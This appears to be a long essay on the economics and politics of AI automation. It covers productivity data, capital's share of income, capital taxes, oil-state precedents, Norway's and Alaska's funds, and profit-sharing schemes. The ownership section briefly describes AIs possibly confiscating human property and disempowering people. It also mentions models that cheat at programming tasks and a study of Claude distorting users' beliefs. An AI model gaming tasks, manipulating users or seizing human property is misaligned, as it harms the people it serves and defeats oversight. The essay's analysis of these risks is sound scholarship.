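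American productivity has since grown much faster than that, though it isn't clear how much of the growth is due to AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that it rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, up from an average of 1.4 per cent a year over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). If AI caused even a tenth of the extra 1.3 points, its effect that year was about twice the yearly average implied by Acemoglu's forecast. The measures differ somewhat, since Brynjolfsson's is output per unit of labour and Acemoglu's also allows for the cost of equipment.

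AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because people didn't use it enough. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, reports that only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used AI every day. The share of working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent in mid-2025, a pace of about three percentage points a year. To add 1.3 per cent to the country's output, people would have had to get over 40 per cent more done in each additional hour of work involving AI. Some programmers might manage that, but most office workers were using AI to help with writing or look things up. This fits the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which most executives had seen no effect.

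US employers added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 1.46 million in 2024, while the economy continued to grow at a healthy rate. The 2025 figure, reported by Fortune, is an official revision of a first estimate of 584,000. Brynjolfsson takes this as a sign that companies are beginning to benefit from their investment in AI. Lower immigration and uncertainty about tariffs may also have held down hiring, and the first year of a productivity boom is hard to tell from an ordinary good year. As with Leontief's horses, the rise in output per worker doesn't show whether the machines were helping people or replacing them.

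Investors are betting on much larger effects. The five biggest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that this spending makes sense if the companies expect a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. The figure reflects investors' expectations, which may be wrong, and Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow to match their spending.

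Nordhaus devised six tests for whether an economy is approaching a singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20 per cent a year. They include faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a growing share of investment in information technology. When he applied them to American data up to about 2015, four were negative or ambiguous and two were weakly positive. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the same indicators. The lab's researchers caution that even if all six pointed the same way, they would be consistent with an AI-driven takeoff but would not prove that one was coming.

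Of these indicators, the capital share comes closest to measuring what Restrepo's model predicts. In Nordhaus's data, it had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. In his simulation, growth takes off visibly once the share reaches 80 per cent, which at that pace would not happen until about 2100. But a slow trend is of little help in predicting a sudden change. In the delivery example, capital's share is 50 per cent until the day machines learn to deliver, and 96 per cent the day after.

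## Who would own the automated economy

If capital's share of income jumps to 96 per cent, what people live on will depend on what they own. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that unless governments tax capital heavily, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time of the jump, or to their heirs. Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford and Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel interviews researchers on his podcast. They define full automation as a state in which machines are plentiful and can make every good and service, or a substitute buyers would accept, and they don't predict when it will arrive.

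### Piketty on the past and the future

The essay's title plays on *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn more on what they save. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns. Piketty attributed this to their being able to afford better managers and having a wider choice of investments.

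Trammell and Patel accept this but doubt that it could have driven inequality ever higher in the past. As long as machines need workers, owners who add more machines push down the return on all of them. Suppose a country's owners have €100 billion of capital earning 10 per cent, or €10 billion a year. If they double their capital and the return falls to 4 per cent, they earn only €8 billion, and the workers who use the extra machines benefit. If the return falls only to 9 per cent, the owners earn €18 billion. Piketty's account needs returns to fall slowly, as in the second case, which requires capital and labour to be gross substitutes.

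Most of the evidence suggests that capital and labour have been gross complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that the economy is short of labour. If capital could already multiply without more workers, each new technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

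Piketty's evidence was that Britain and France had unusually little capital in the mid-20th century, yet capital's share of income dipped instead of rising. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital strictly at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who argues that the pattern reverses if one leaves out housing and accounts properly for depreciation and prices.

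None of this protects anyone from full automation, which would turn capital and labour into substitutes, so returns would hold up.

### What Americans own now

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The wealth estimate is shaky, since they originally gave 0.83, from a UBS report that has since gone offline. If everyone held their wealth in the same fund, which owned a small piece of all the capital in the world, full automation would raise the coefficient for income to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

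People own different kinds of capital, and shares in public companies are very unevenly distributed, with a Gini coefficient over 0.9. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of those shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the poorer half of the country owns 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Among the poorer half, real estate makes up about half of all wealth. A house is a poor way to share in the growth of an AI economy, because nobody needs it to make chips, robots or electricity. Most of its value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being close to other people. The land itself is often cheap. For the price of the median American house, about $411,000, a buyer could get more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Solar farms and robot factories might eventually make land expensive, which would help homeowners.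 A house with no mortgage also saves its owner from paying rent, but the owner still needs money for food.

### How saving widens the gap

If two owners each start with €1 million and earn 10 per cent a year, the one who saves 90 per cent of her income will see her fortune grow by 9 per cent a year, while the one who saves 50 per cent will see his grow by 5 per cent.

| Years | Saves 90% | Saves 50% | Ratio |
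|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €1 million | €1 million | 1 |
| 50 | €74 million | €11.5 million | 6.5 |
| 100 | €5.5 billion | €132 million | 42 |

Both owners become very rich. The thriftier one spends less than the other for the first 43 years, but after a century she has nearly 98 per cent of their combined wealth. Someone who started with no capital and couldn't earn a wage would still have nothing.

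Trammell and Patel also expect the rich to keep earning higher returns, partly because ordinary savers can't easily invest in private companies. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. When a firm's value lies in secret technology, outsiders struggle to judge what the firm is worth, and explaining the technology could reveal the secret. Such firms can raise money from a few large investors with the means to investigate. By late 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but its early investors had already gained from years of growth that the public couldn't invest in. AI might narrow the gap by making it cheaper to pool small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap would close.

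Today, new entrepreneurs regularly overtake families with old fortunes. If the entrepreneurs are AIs that investors already own, this source of turnover disappears. Old fortunes would then shrink mainly when somebody squandered them, and heirs couldn't earn the money back by working. Families would have more reason to put their money in trusts that stop descendants from spending it quickly.

### Why poor countries could stop catching up

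For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries have many workers with little equipment, so importing a machine and learning to use it raises output a lot. A sewing machine in Dhaka can be a better investment than one in Munich because its operator is paid less. A sewing robot that needs no operator does the same work in both cities, so Dhaka's lower operator wages would not make it a better investment there.

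Trammell and Patel take this point from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 2021 that catch-up growth would end once capital could easily replace labour. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it had at the start. If one country were 20 times as rich per person as another and both grew by 10 per cent a year, both would be more than 100 times as rich after 50 years, but the first would still be 20 times as rich as the second.

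Natural resources would help only some countries. They account for about 5 per cent of the world's income, so the poorest countries would get only that share even if they owned all of them. Foreigners already own much of the resource wealth in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel propose the same remedy as Piketty, a worldwide tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes. They would prefer governments to redistribute capital itself, because people who received only cash would own none of the machines. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidize small ones, perhaps starting with a payment for every baby. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing people's wealth while they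 are alive.

The tax would still slow growth. To stop the gap between the two owners from widening, a government would have to take about 44 per cent of the thriftier owner's capital income every year, equivalent to a 4.4 per cent wealth tax. After 50 years, the pair would have €23 million between them instead of €86 million. The people who received the tax money would own some of the missing capital if they invested it, but none of that capital would exist if they spent it all. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because an automated economy grows by accumulating capital, but they consider it worthwhile.

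Capital flight would also become easier, since a robot factory doesn't need skilled workers nearby. Owners can move capital abroad by letting old equipment wear out and building its replacement elsewhere. This is quicker when equipment loses value faster. By the old rule of thumb, equipment lost 5 to 10 per cent of its value each year, but AI chips lose about 30 per cent. Faster growth also speeds up the move. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much as the other after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, but within a year at 100 per cent.

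All countries would therefore have to cooperate. A country that refused might attract so much capital that it outgrew the rest and could threaten any country that tried to punish it. Trammell and Patel have only a "tenuous hope" that AI will make such agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Land and other natural resources can't move abroad, but a tax on them can't raise more than they earn. A flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, as Trammell and Patel acknowledged in a later note. But it would let ownership become more and more concentrated, because people who save nearly everything would pay very little for decades. Governments could also own capital themselves, as some already do through public wealth funds.

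### Who would really pay the tax

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks a capital tax would mostly hurt workers. He assumes that people save only if they get a certain return after tax. If they want 5 per cent and the government takes half the return, a machine has to earn 10 per cent before anyone will build it. Machines that would have earned 7 per cent never get built, and the workers who would have used them earn less. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital elsewhere, but they could still spend their money instead of saving it. On these assumptions, workers lose more in wages than the tax raises, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

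This matters only while people still earn wages, which Albrecht thinks they could do for a long time. For labour's share of income to fall to zero, either machines must replace people perfectly at everything, or capital must always earn enough to make savers want more of it. If AI equipment loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return, new machines must keep earning more than 33 per cent a year, however many already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 per cent.

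The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that it makes no sense to ask how easily capital replaces labour once it has already done so. He and Albrecht are largely discussing different periods. Albrecht's warning is convincing for the decades when people still work alongside machines. Once machines have taken over the work, there are few wages left for the tax to lower, and people without property need the money even if the tax slows growth. But a government that waits until then may find the owners of capital too powerful to tax.

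In November 2026 Californians rejected a much smaller tax, Proposition 40, which would have taken a one-time 5 per cent of most of the wealth of the state's billionaires. Its supporters expected it to raise $100 billion. According to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax*, a Stanford study found that it would probably raise only $30 billion, and that departing billionaires had already put $540 billion, 30 per cent of the state's billionaire wealth, out of the tax's reach. Five per cent of the remaining wealth would be $63 billion, so the study must have allowed for other losses too. Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu supported the tax, and Stiglitz pointed out that venture funding in California had grown since it was proposed.

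According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, the proposal lost, with 52 per cent voting against it, after opponents outspent supporters ten to one. Voters also narrowly approved a rival measure that bans new state taxes on financial assets. Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes* notes that the rival measure amends the state constitution, though a later ballot could undo it.

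Moving from California to Texas is much easier than escaping a tax that every country collects, so we can learn little about a global tax from the departures. The vote is a bigger problem for Trammell and Patel's expectation that democracies will find it easier to redistribute income as more of it comes from capital. Billionaires helped fund a campaign of nearly $400 million against the tax and won in a heavily Democratic state. But the vote was close, and voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million.

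### Whether people would need to own the machines

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, wonders in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026) why it would matter who owned robots that could satisfy everyone's material wishes. Even an AI that can do every job for everyone might not do so, because machines in a market serve whoever can pay. Zvi makes this point against people who trust markets to solve the problem. Prices may fall a long way, but a person with no income can't afford even low prices.

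The sums needed to prevent this look small beside such an economy's output. World output is about $120 trillion a year, or $15,000 per person. If it grew tenfold, a government that collected 10 per cent of it could give everyone on Earth today's average income. Zvi therefore doesn't object to extreme inequality in itself. He would happily become a thousand times richer while somebody else owned a galaxy, provided the owner couldn't use it to gain power over him.

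Thompson also expects people to keep earning money from one another. In 1810, 81 per cent of American workers were in agriculture. By 2010 only about 1 per cent were, and most of the rest had jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He thinks people will always want art, company and entertainment from other people, and gives podcasting as an example.

There is some evidence for such a preference. In a 2026 interview with Patel and Trammell, the economist Alex Imas described an experiment in which people would pay much more for a unique art print made by a person than for one made by an AI. When there were 500 copies, the value of the human's print fell sharply, while the value of the AI's stayed the same. Buyers seem to have paid for a connection with the artist, which is hard to sell in large quantities.

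Even so, people may not earn much from others' taste for human work. Trammell expects people to keep finding new things to buy, leaving human work a small share of spending, though he concedes that it could go either way. In the same interview, he imagined an economist in medieval Mongolia predicting that once machines supplied all the yurts, yogurt and transport anyone wanted, people would spend the rest of their money on singers. People instead found thousands of new things to buy, and singers still get a tiny share.

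### Whether the owners would stay in charge

Zvi agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he thinks they leave out the more serious danger. They assume that people will still own the capital and manage it sensibly, and that the law will always protect property of any size. If AIs could own property, the best investors among them would soon hold most of it. Zvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal ownership to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon and waving it at the sea. Thompson also finds it odd to imagine an AI that can do everything yet still obeys people and the property law of 2025.

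Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if everyone obeyed the law. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital, which was mainly land, and dominated politics. Industry needed enormous investment, so they should have been in an ideal position to profit, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, often without violence. The highest returns came from factories and railways, which they didn't understand as well as the industrialists did. They also couldn't buy a share of everything, because many founders started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their own profits.

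If newcomers keep 1 per cent of the wealth each time the economy renews its capital, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. If they keep half, which Millidge considers closer to the historical rate, the share falls below 1 per cent after seven. Rapid growth makes the rounds shorter. But the newcomers in Britain were people, and today's AIs can't legally own anything. Unless that changes, the wealth would pass to the people who founded or ran AI companies, and humanity as a whole would lose none of it.

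Millidge's point about management would hold even if AIs owned no property. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and would know even less if an AI ran it faster than anyone could follow. They might vote to dismiss the AI, but they would probably have to replace it with another whose plans they understood no better. Millidge thinks companies have little reason to build AIs that act independently over long periods. But Andon Labs' Pion, which gives agents banking access to run a customer's company, suggests that some businesses want AIs close to this.

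He doesn't expect this to make people poor. Many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did, and people could similarly become richer while their share of the economy shrank. Some aristocratic families also kept their property even as the aristocracy lost political power. The Grosvenors still own much of London's Mayfair and Belgravia, which they acquired through a marriage in 1677, although the House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation in 1911. If humanity followed the same path, people would still have an income but would eventually lose political power.

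That income depends on powerful AIs continuing to respect human property. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that they would have selfish reasons to do so. The other 49 American states could easily seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion, but everyone else would then wonder who was next and stop investing. He points to Russia, where the economy collapsed after the Bolsheviks seized industry and crops between 1918 and 1921. AIs that owned property and traded with one another would want to avoid setting a precedent for seizing property, even if they didn't care about people.

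Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI overtakes everyone, because that AI would have no partners to frighten, or if AIs coordinate well enough not to need property law. In early January 2026, he put the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent, which looks low now that METR has found AI speeding up its own development at Anthropic. His most worrying historical case is Tasmania, where British settlers took everything from a people with much simpler technology and no authorities to negotiate with. He thinks a gradual transition, with AIs and people working in the same organizations, would be much safer.

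But owners can rob one group without frightening the rest. Henry VIII seized the English monasteries' land between 1536 and 1541 and sold much of it to other landowners. Private property survived, and the buyers defended their purchases so firmly that even his Catholic daughter Mary couldn't take the land back. AIs might likewise agree to confiscate what people owned while respecting one another's property. Zvi thinks they would be tempted if people had a lot of wealth and little power.

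AIs might also respect property because their developers had trained them to obey the law. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought money and ownership could survive this way, since nobody would have time to replace the existing system. Another replied that today's models still cheat at programming tasks, so developers haven't yet made them follow rules reliably.

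Trammell and Patel think people could keep political power because many of them could still cause great damage, for instance with engineered viruses. Jan Kulveit, who has written on gradual disempowerment, answered that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A state that feared these weapons would also have a reason to want fewer people, or to watch people more closely.

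Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, would rather give AIs reasons to obey the law. He compares people in an AI economy to American pensioners, who receive roughly 20 per cent of the income of workers earning six figures. The workers pay because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse for them, not out of affection for pensioners. At a tax rate of 99 per cent, many would leave. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib similarly propose, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, giving AIs basic rights to make contracts and hold property so that humans and AIs both gain more from trade than from conflict.

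Such rights might make human property safer, but they would also allow the losses Millidge describes, because AIs could then build up wealth. Workers also have a reason to protect pensioners, because they expect to grow old themselves. People might lack that protection in an automated economy, since no AI will become a human pensioner, though newer models could make it obsolete. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, discusses with Assadi whether AIs would fear being next to lose their property, and whether they might retire. An AI that expected to live on its savings one day would have a reason to protect the savings of people who already did.

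## What oil states suggest about income that does not depend on people

Some governments already live on income that depends little on their citizens' work. Oil brings in around 90 per cent of Kuwait's public revenue, and pumping it takes only a small workforce. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, because economists use "rent" for income from controlling something scarce. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, gives the usual definition, which is that foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help to generate it. If AI did nearly all the work, other governments could have a similar kind of income.

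A government funded by taxes needs people who earn enough to pay them and are reasonably willing to. Oil money can replace those taxes, and people who pay little tax may demand less say in return. The ruler can also spend the money on jobs and favours, or on police. Ross adds that getting rich from oil may not bring the social changes, such as better education, that tend to produce democracy. He also quotes a sceptic, John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, although heavy taxes there had caused revolts.

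### Whether oil keeps rulers in power

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but crops didn't. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and the money usually goes to them or to private traders before any reaches the state.

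Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons can mislead. Weak institutions may keep a country from developing other industries, which makes it look dependent on oil, and may also keep it from becoming democratic. Oil dependence and the lack of democracy would then have the same cause. They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past, which removes the influence of national traits that never change. They found no resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight became less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

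Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth per person a year, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when oil-producing countries nationalized the industry. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. From about 1980, countries below the $100 mark became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it, and the difference was fivefold with the mark at $500.

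They also found a flaw in comparing countries only with their own past. Most oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries democratized much more, so the oil states' gains alone don't show that oil promotes democracy.

The effect isn't huge. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years, or by 4.7 points if they date the start of the curse to 1984 instead of 1980. They think these figures understate oil's effect on autocracies, because other studies find that oil keeps autocracies in place but has no average effect on democracies. They also admit that they can't prove nationalization was the cause. Latin America doesn't fit the pattern well. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the region's oil-rich countries were on average more democratic than their neighbours,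 and its dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize than those without.

The best evidence that oil itself affects democracy comes from countries that began to run out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the group average. Fifteen years after it, the scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend, or 13 in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, elections became more competitive, and protests for democracy increased. The peaks came in different years, so it is hard to think of another cause that would have coincided with each one, though one is possible.

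Oil probably helps autocrats stay in power. There is much less evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies, and most of the leading AI companies are in a democracy.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) apply the argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can threaten their rulers' hold on power by voting or rebelling. Once AI does the work, the first reason disappears.

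Schooling is a simple example. Suppose an extra year of school costs the state €10,000 and raises a person's earnings by €3,000 a year for 40 years. If the state takes 40 per cent in tax, it gets back €48,000. If AI reduces the gain to €300 a year, the state gets back €4,800 and loses money on every pupil. Drago and Laine make this point in response to people who expect teaching to survive automation because parents want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but the state would have less reason to pay for schools.

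People without wages lose the means to press their demands. Companies that sell to them shrink, while those that supply energy, land and chips to other companies do well. The state taxes the successful companies, which gives it good reason to serve their interests. A country that taxed them heavily to support its citizens might fall behind one that didn't.

Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one caused by oil. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to prepare people for other work. An oil state also needs human soldiers and officials, whom AI and robots might replace. A state that gets its income from AI would depend on a few companies, which, unlike an oil field, can lobby and threaten to leave.

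Drago and Laine's own examples show that income alone doesn't determine how people fare. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource rents of a little over $8,000 per person a year, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that oil-rich rulers pay for welfare when they fear being overthrown. Oman's sultan came to power during a Marxist rebellion, while Equatorial Guinea's president faced no comparable movement.

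If they are right, a state that doesn't need its people's work may still treat its people well as long as they can revolt or vote. But a ruler with enough surveillance and armed robots might have little to fear from an uprising.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas resources supply about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 30 per cent in Norway. They would take a shift towards these resource figures as a sign that the curse had begun. But Norway is among the best-governed countries in the world and Congo is among the five poorest, even though their figures are nearly the same. The measure may therefore show that a government could neglect its people without showing that it will.

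But being needed helps people only if they are free to withhold what others need. Planters in the American South needed enslaved workers badly, and used the law and violence to keep them enslaved.

### From the economy to culture and the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) generalize the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account, people keep institutions on their side through deliberate acts, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and, less visibly, because the institutions can't work without them. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

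People do most of the work and buying in the economy. In the United States, workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, so companies mostly produce what people want. If wages disappear, companies produce for whoever has the money. The state needs taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and judges, and some of them can refuse an order. Culture also depends on people, since ideas have had to spread from person to person. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, passed on and read much of what circulates, a harmful belief could survive despite the damage it did.

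This could all happen without any AI planning it. Competition pushes companies to remove people from their decisions, and a ministry may similarly let software draft its rules because the software is faster. Each decision may be sensible on its own, and each AI may do exactly what its user asked.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to repair another shifts the burden onto the second. For instance, people might vote for a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People who used to fund the state would then depend on it, so the state would gain power over them just as it came to need them less. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence both the government and what voters believe, as the tobacco industry did for decades with far less money and without AI to write its material.

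Andersen and Ross's findings on oil support the same conclusion. Oil became a political problem when governments took the profits from foreign companies, which had kept the money for themselves, and could spend it on staying in power. A state that captured most of the income from AI would be able to share it with its citizens, but also to govern without their consent.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable or grow richer while their influence shrinks, and a worse one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Kuwait partly illustrates the milder outcome. Its citizens have long enjoyed public jobs, cheap electricity and free health care, and they used to elect the most assertive parliament in the Gulf. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to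 four years. Since then the government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and with it the benefits that only citizens receive.

Critics can fairly ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, especially with AI to help them. If everyone had a loyal assistant as capable as any company's, it could read draft laws, spot bad deals and organize voters. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their remedies, along with rules that require human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AIs may own. They are less hopeful about the rules, because people have more reason to get around a restriction the more money it costs, and a country that restricts AI alone may lose ground to others. They conclude that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. A delegate also can't do much for a client who has nothing to bargain with.

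The theory is also hard to test, since it predicts a slow loss of influence that could look like prosperity for years. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of company decisions that AIs make and the complexity of laws. In January 2026 two of them joined researchers at Anthropic in a study that searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 77,000 such cases a day. But the study looked at individuals, so it does little to test the theory's main claims, which are about institutions.

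To build part of the remedy, Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which aimed to make models that serve their individual users. The company has since joined Thinking Machines, a larger AI developer, according to MATS's *Luke Drago*. Spreading powerful AI widely may also conflict with keeping it safe, because a model that follows every user's instructions will follow those of dangerous users too. Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) lists this conflict among its topics. Drago and Laine propose strengthening defences against attacks first, so that governments have less excuse to centralize control.

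### Norway

Norway found oil in the North Sea in 1969. In Ross's figures for 1995, its fuel exports were worth 13.5 per cent of its economy, more than twice the share in Indonesia. Norway is still one of the most democratic countries in the world.

Norway had a constitution from 1814, governments answerable to parliament from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913. It also had independent courts, a competent civil service, and an economy supported by shipping and cheap hydroelectric power. The oil money therefore went to officials who already had to account for it. *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, by Masi, Savoia and Sen, finds a similar pattern in developing countries. Rents from resources such as oil generally weaken a state's ability to collect taxes, but not where institutions place firm limits on the executive.

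Norway takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits in tax and owns large stakes in the fields. The state's net income from oil goes into a fund that parliament set up in 1990, which now holds roughly $2 trillion. The fund invests only abroad, so that oil money doesn't flood the home economy, and it owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Under a 2001 rule, governments should on average take no more from the fund each year than its expected return after inflation, which they first estimated at 4 per cent and have put at 3 per cent since 2017.

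Divided among 5.6 million Norwegians, $2 trillion is about $357,000 each, and 3 per cent of that is about $10,700 a year. The money goes into the budget rather than directly to individuals, and pays for hospitals, roads and pensions alongside ordinary taxes.

Norway is a less reassuring precedent for full automation than it looks. According to Drago and Laine, about 70 per cent of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most of that depends on workers. Norway's record therefore does not show how a government would behave if it could do without them.

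### Alaska

Alaska pays its oil money out in cash. It became a state in 1959, with an elected legislature and courts bound by the US Constitution. Oil companies found the Prudhoe Bay field in 1968, and a year later they paid the state $900 million for drilling rights, several times its annual budget. The legislature spent the money within a few years, and many Alaskans thought they had gained little from it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

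Since 1982 the state has used some of those earnings to pay a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children. The law bases the dividend on the fund's average earnings over five years. Alaska also abolished its income tax in 1980, so when oil revenue fell after 2014, the state had few other sources of income. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the dividend. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the veto was legal, because the constitution protects the fund but does not mention the payment.

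| Year | Dividend per person | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First payment |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last payment before the cuts |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor vetoes about half |
| 2022 | $3,284 | High oil prices in an election year, with an extra payment for energy costs |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature sets the amount; the old formula would have given roughly $3,800 |

After inflation, the 2025 payment was worth less than a third of the first one. The fund had grown to more than $80 billion, or about $108,000 per resident. The state now draws about 5 per cent of the fund a year, or about $5,400 per resident. People received less than a fifth of that in cash, and the rest went mostly to public services.

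Alaskans tried to defend the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy became governor after promising full payments. He couldn't get them through the legislature because they would have required a new tax or deep cuts to schools and health care. This was a dispute in a working democracy over two uses of public money, and Alaskans benefited from both. But the 1976 amendment protected only the fund and left the payment to later politicians, who cut it when money was short.

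### Plans to share the profits from AI

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The promise costs almost nothing while such profits are unlikely, so a company might sign early to win goodwill from governments and staff. The share rises as profits grow relative to world output. The dollar amounts here use the paper's illustrative rates and today's world output of about $120 trillion.

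| Part of a company's yearly profit | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| First $120 billion (0.1% of world output) | 0% |
| From there to $1.2 trillion (1%) | 1% |
| From there to $12 trillion (10%) | 20% |
| Anything above that | 50% |

A company that made $6 trillion a year would give away 1 per cent of $1.08 trillion and 20 per cent of $4.8 trillion, or about $971 billion. Divided among eight billion people, that is $121 each. This would be a great deal of money for the poorest tenth of the world, but most Europeans would hardly notice it. No major developer appears to have signed such a clause.

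OpenAI once had a stronger arrangement. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps was to go to the non-profit that controlled it. Drago and Laine noted in April 2025 that the company was trying to remove the caps, and it did so that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation also appoints the company's directors.

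OpenAI pays no dividend, and the Foundation makes grants, so nobody can expect a cheque from the Foundation. If its stake paid 3 per cent a year and it gave all of that income away, the total would be $3.9 billion a year, or about $11 for each of 340 million Americans. Shared among everyone on Earth, it would be 49 cents each.

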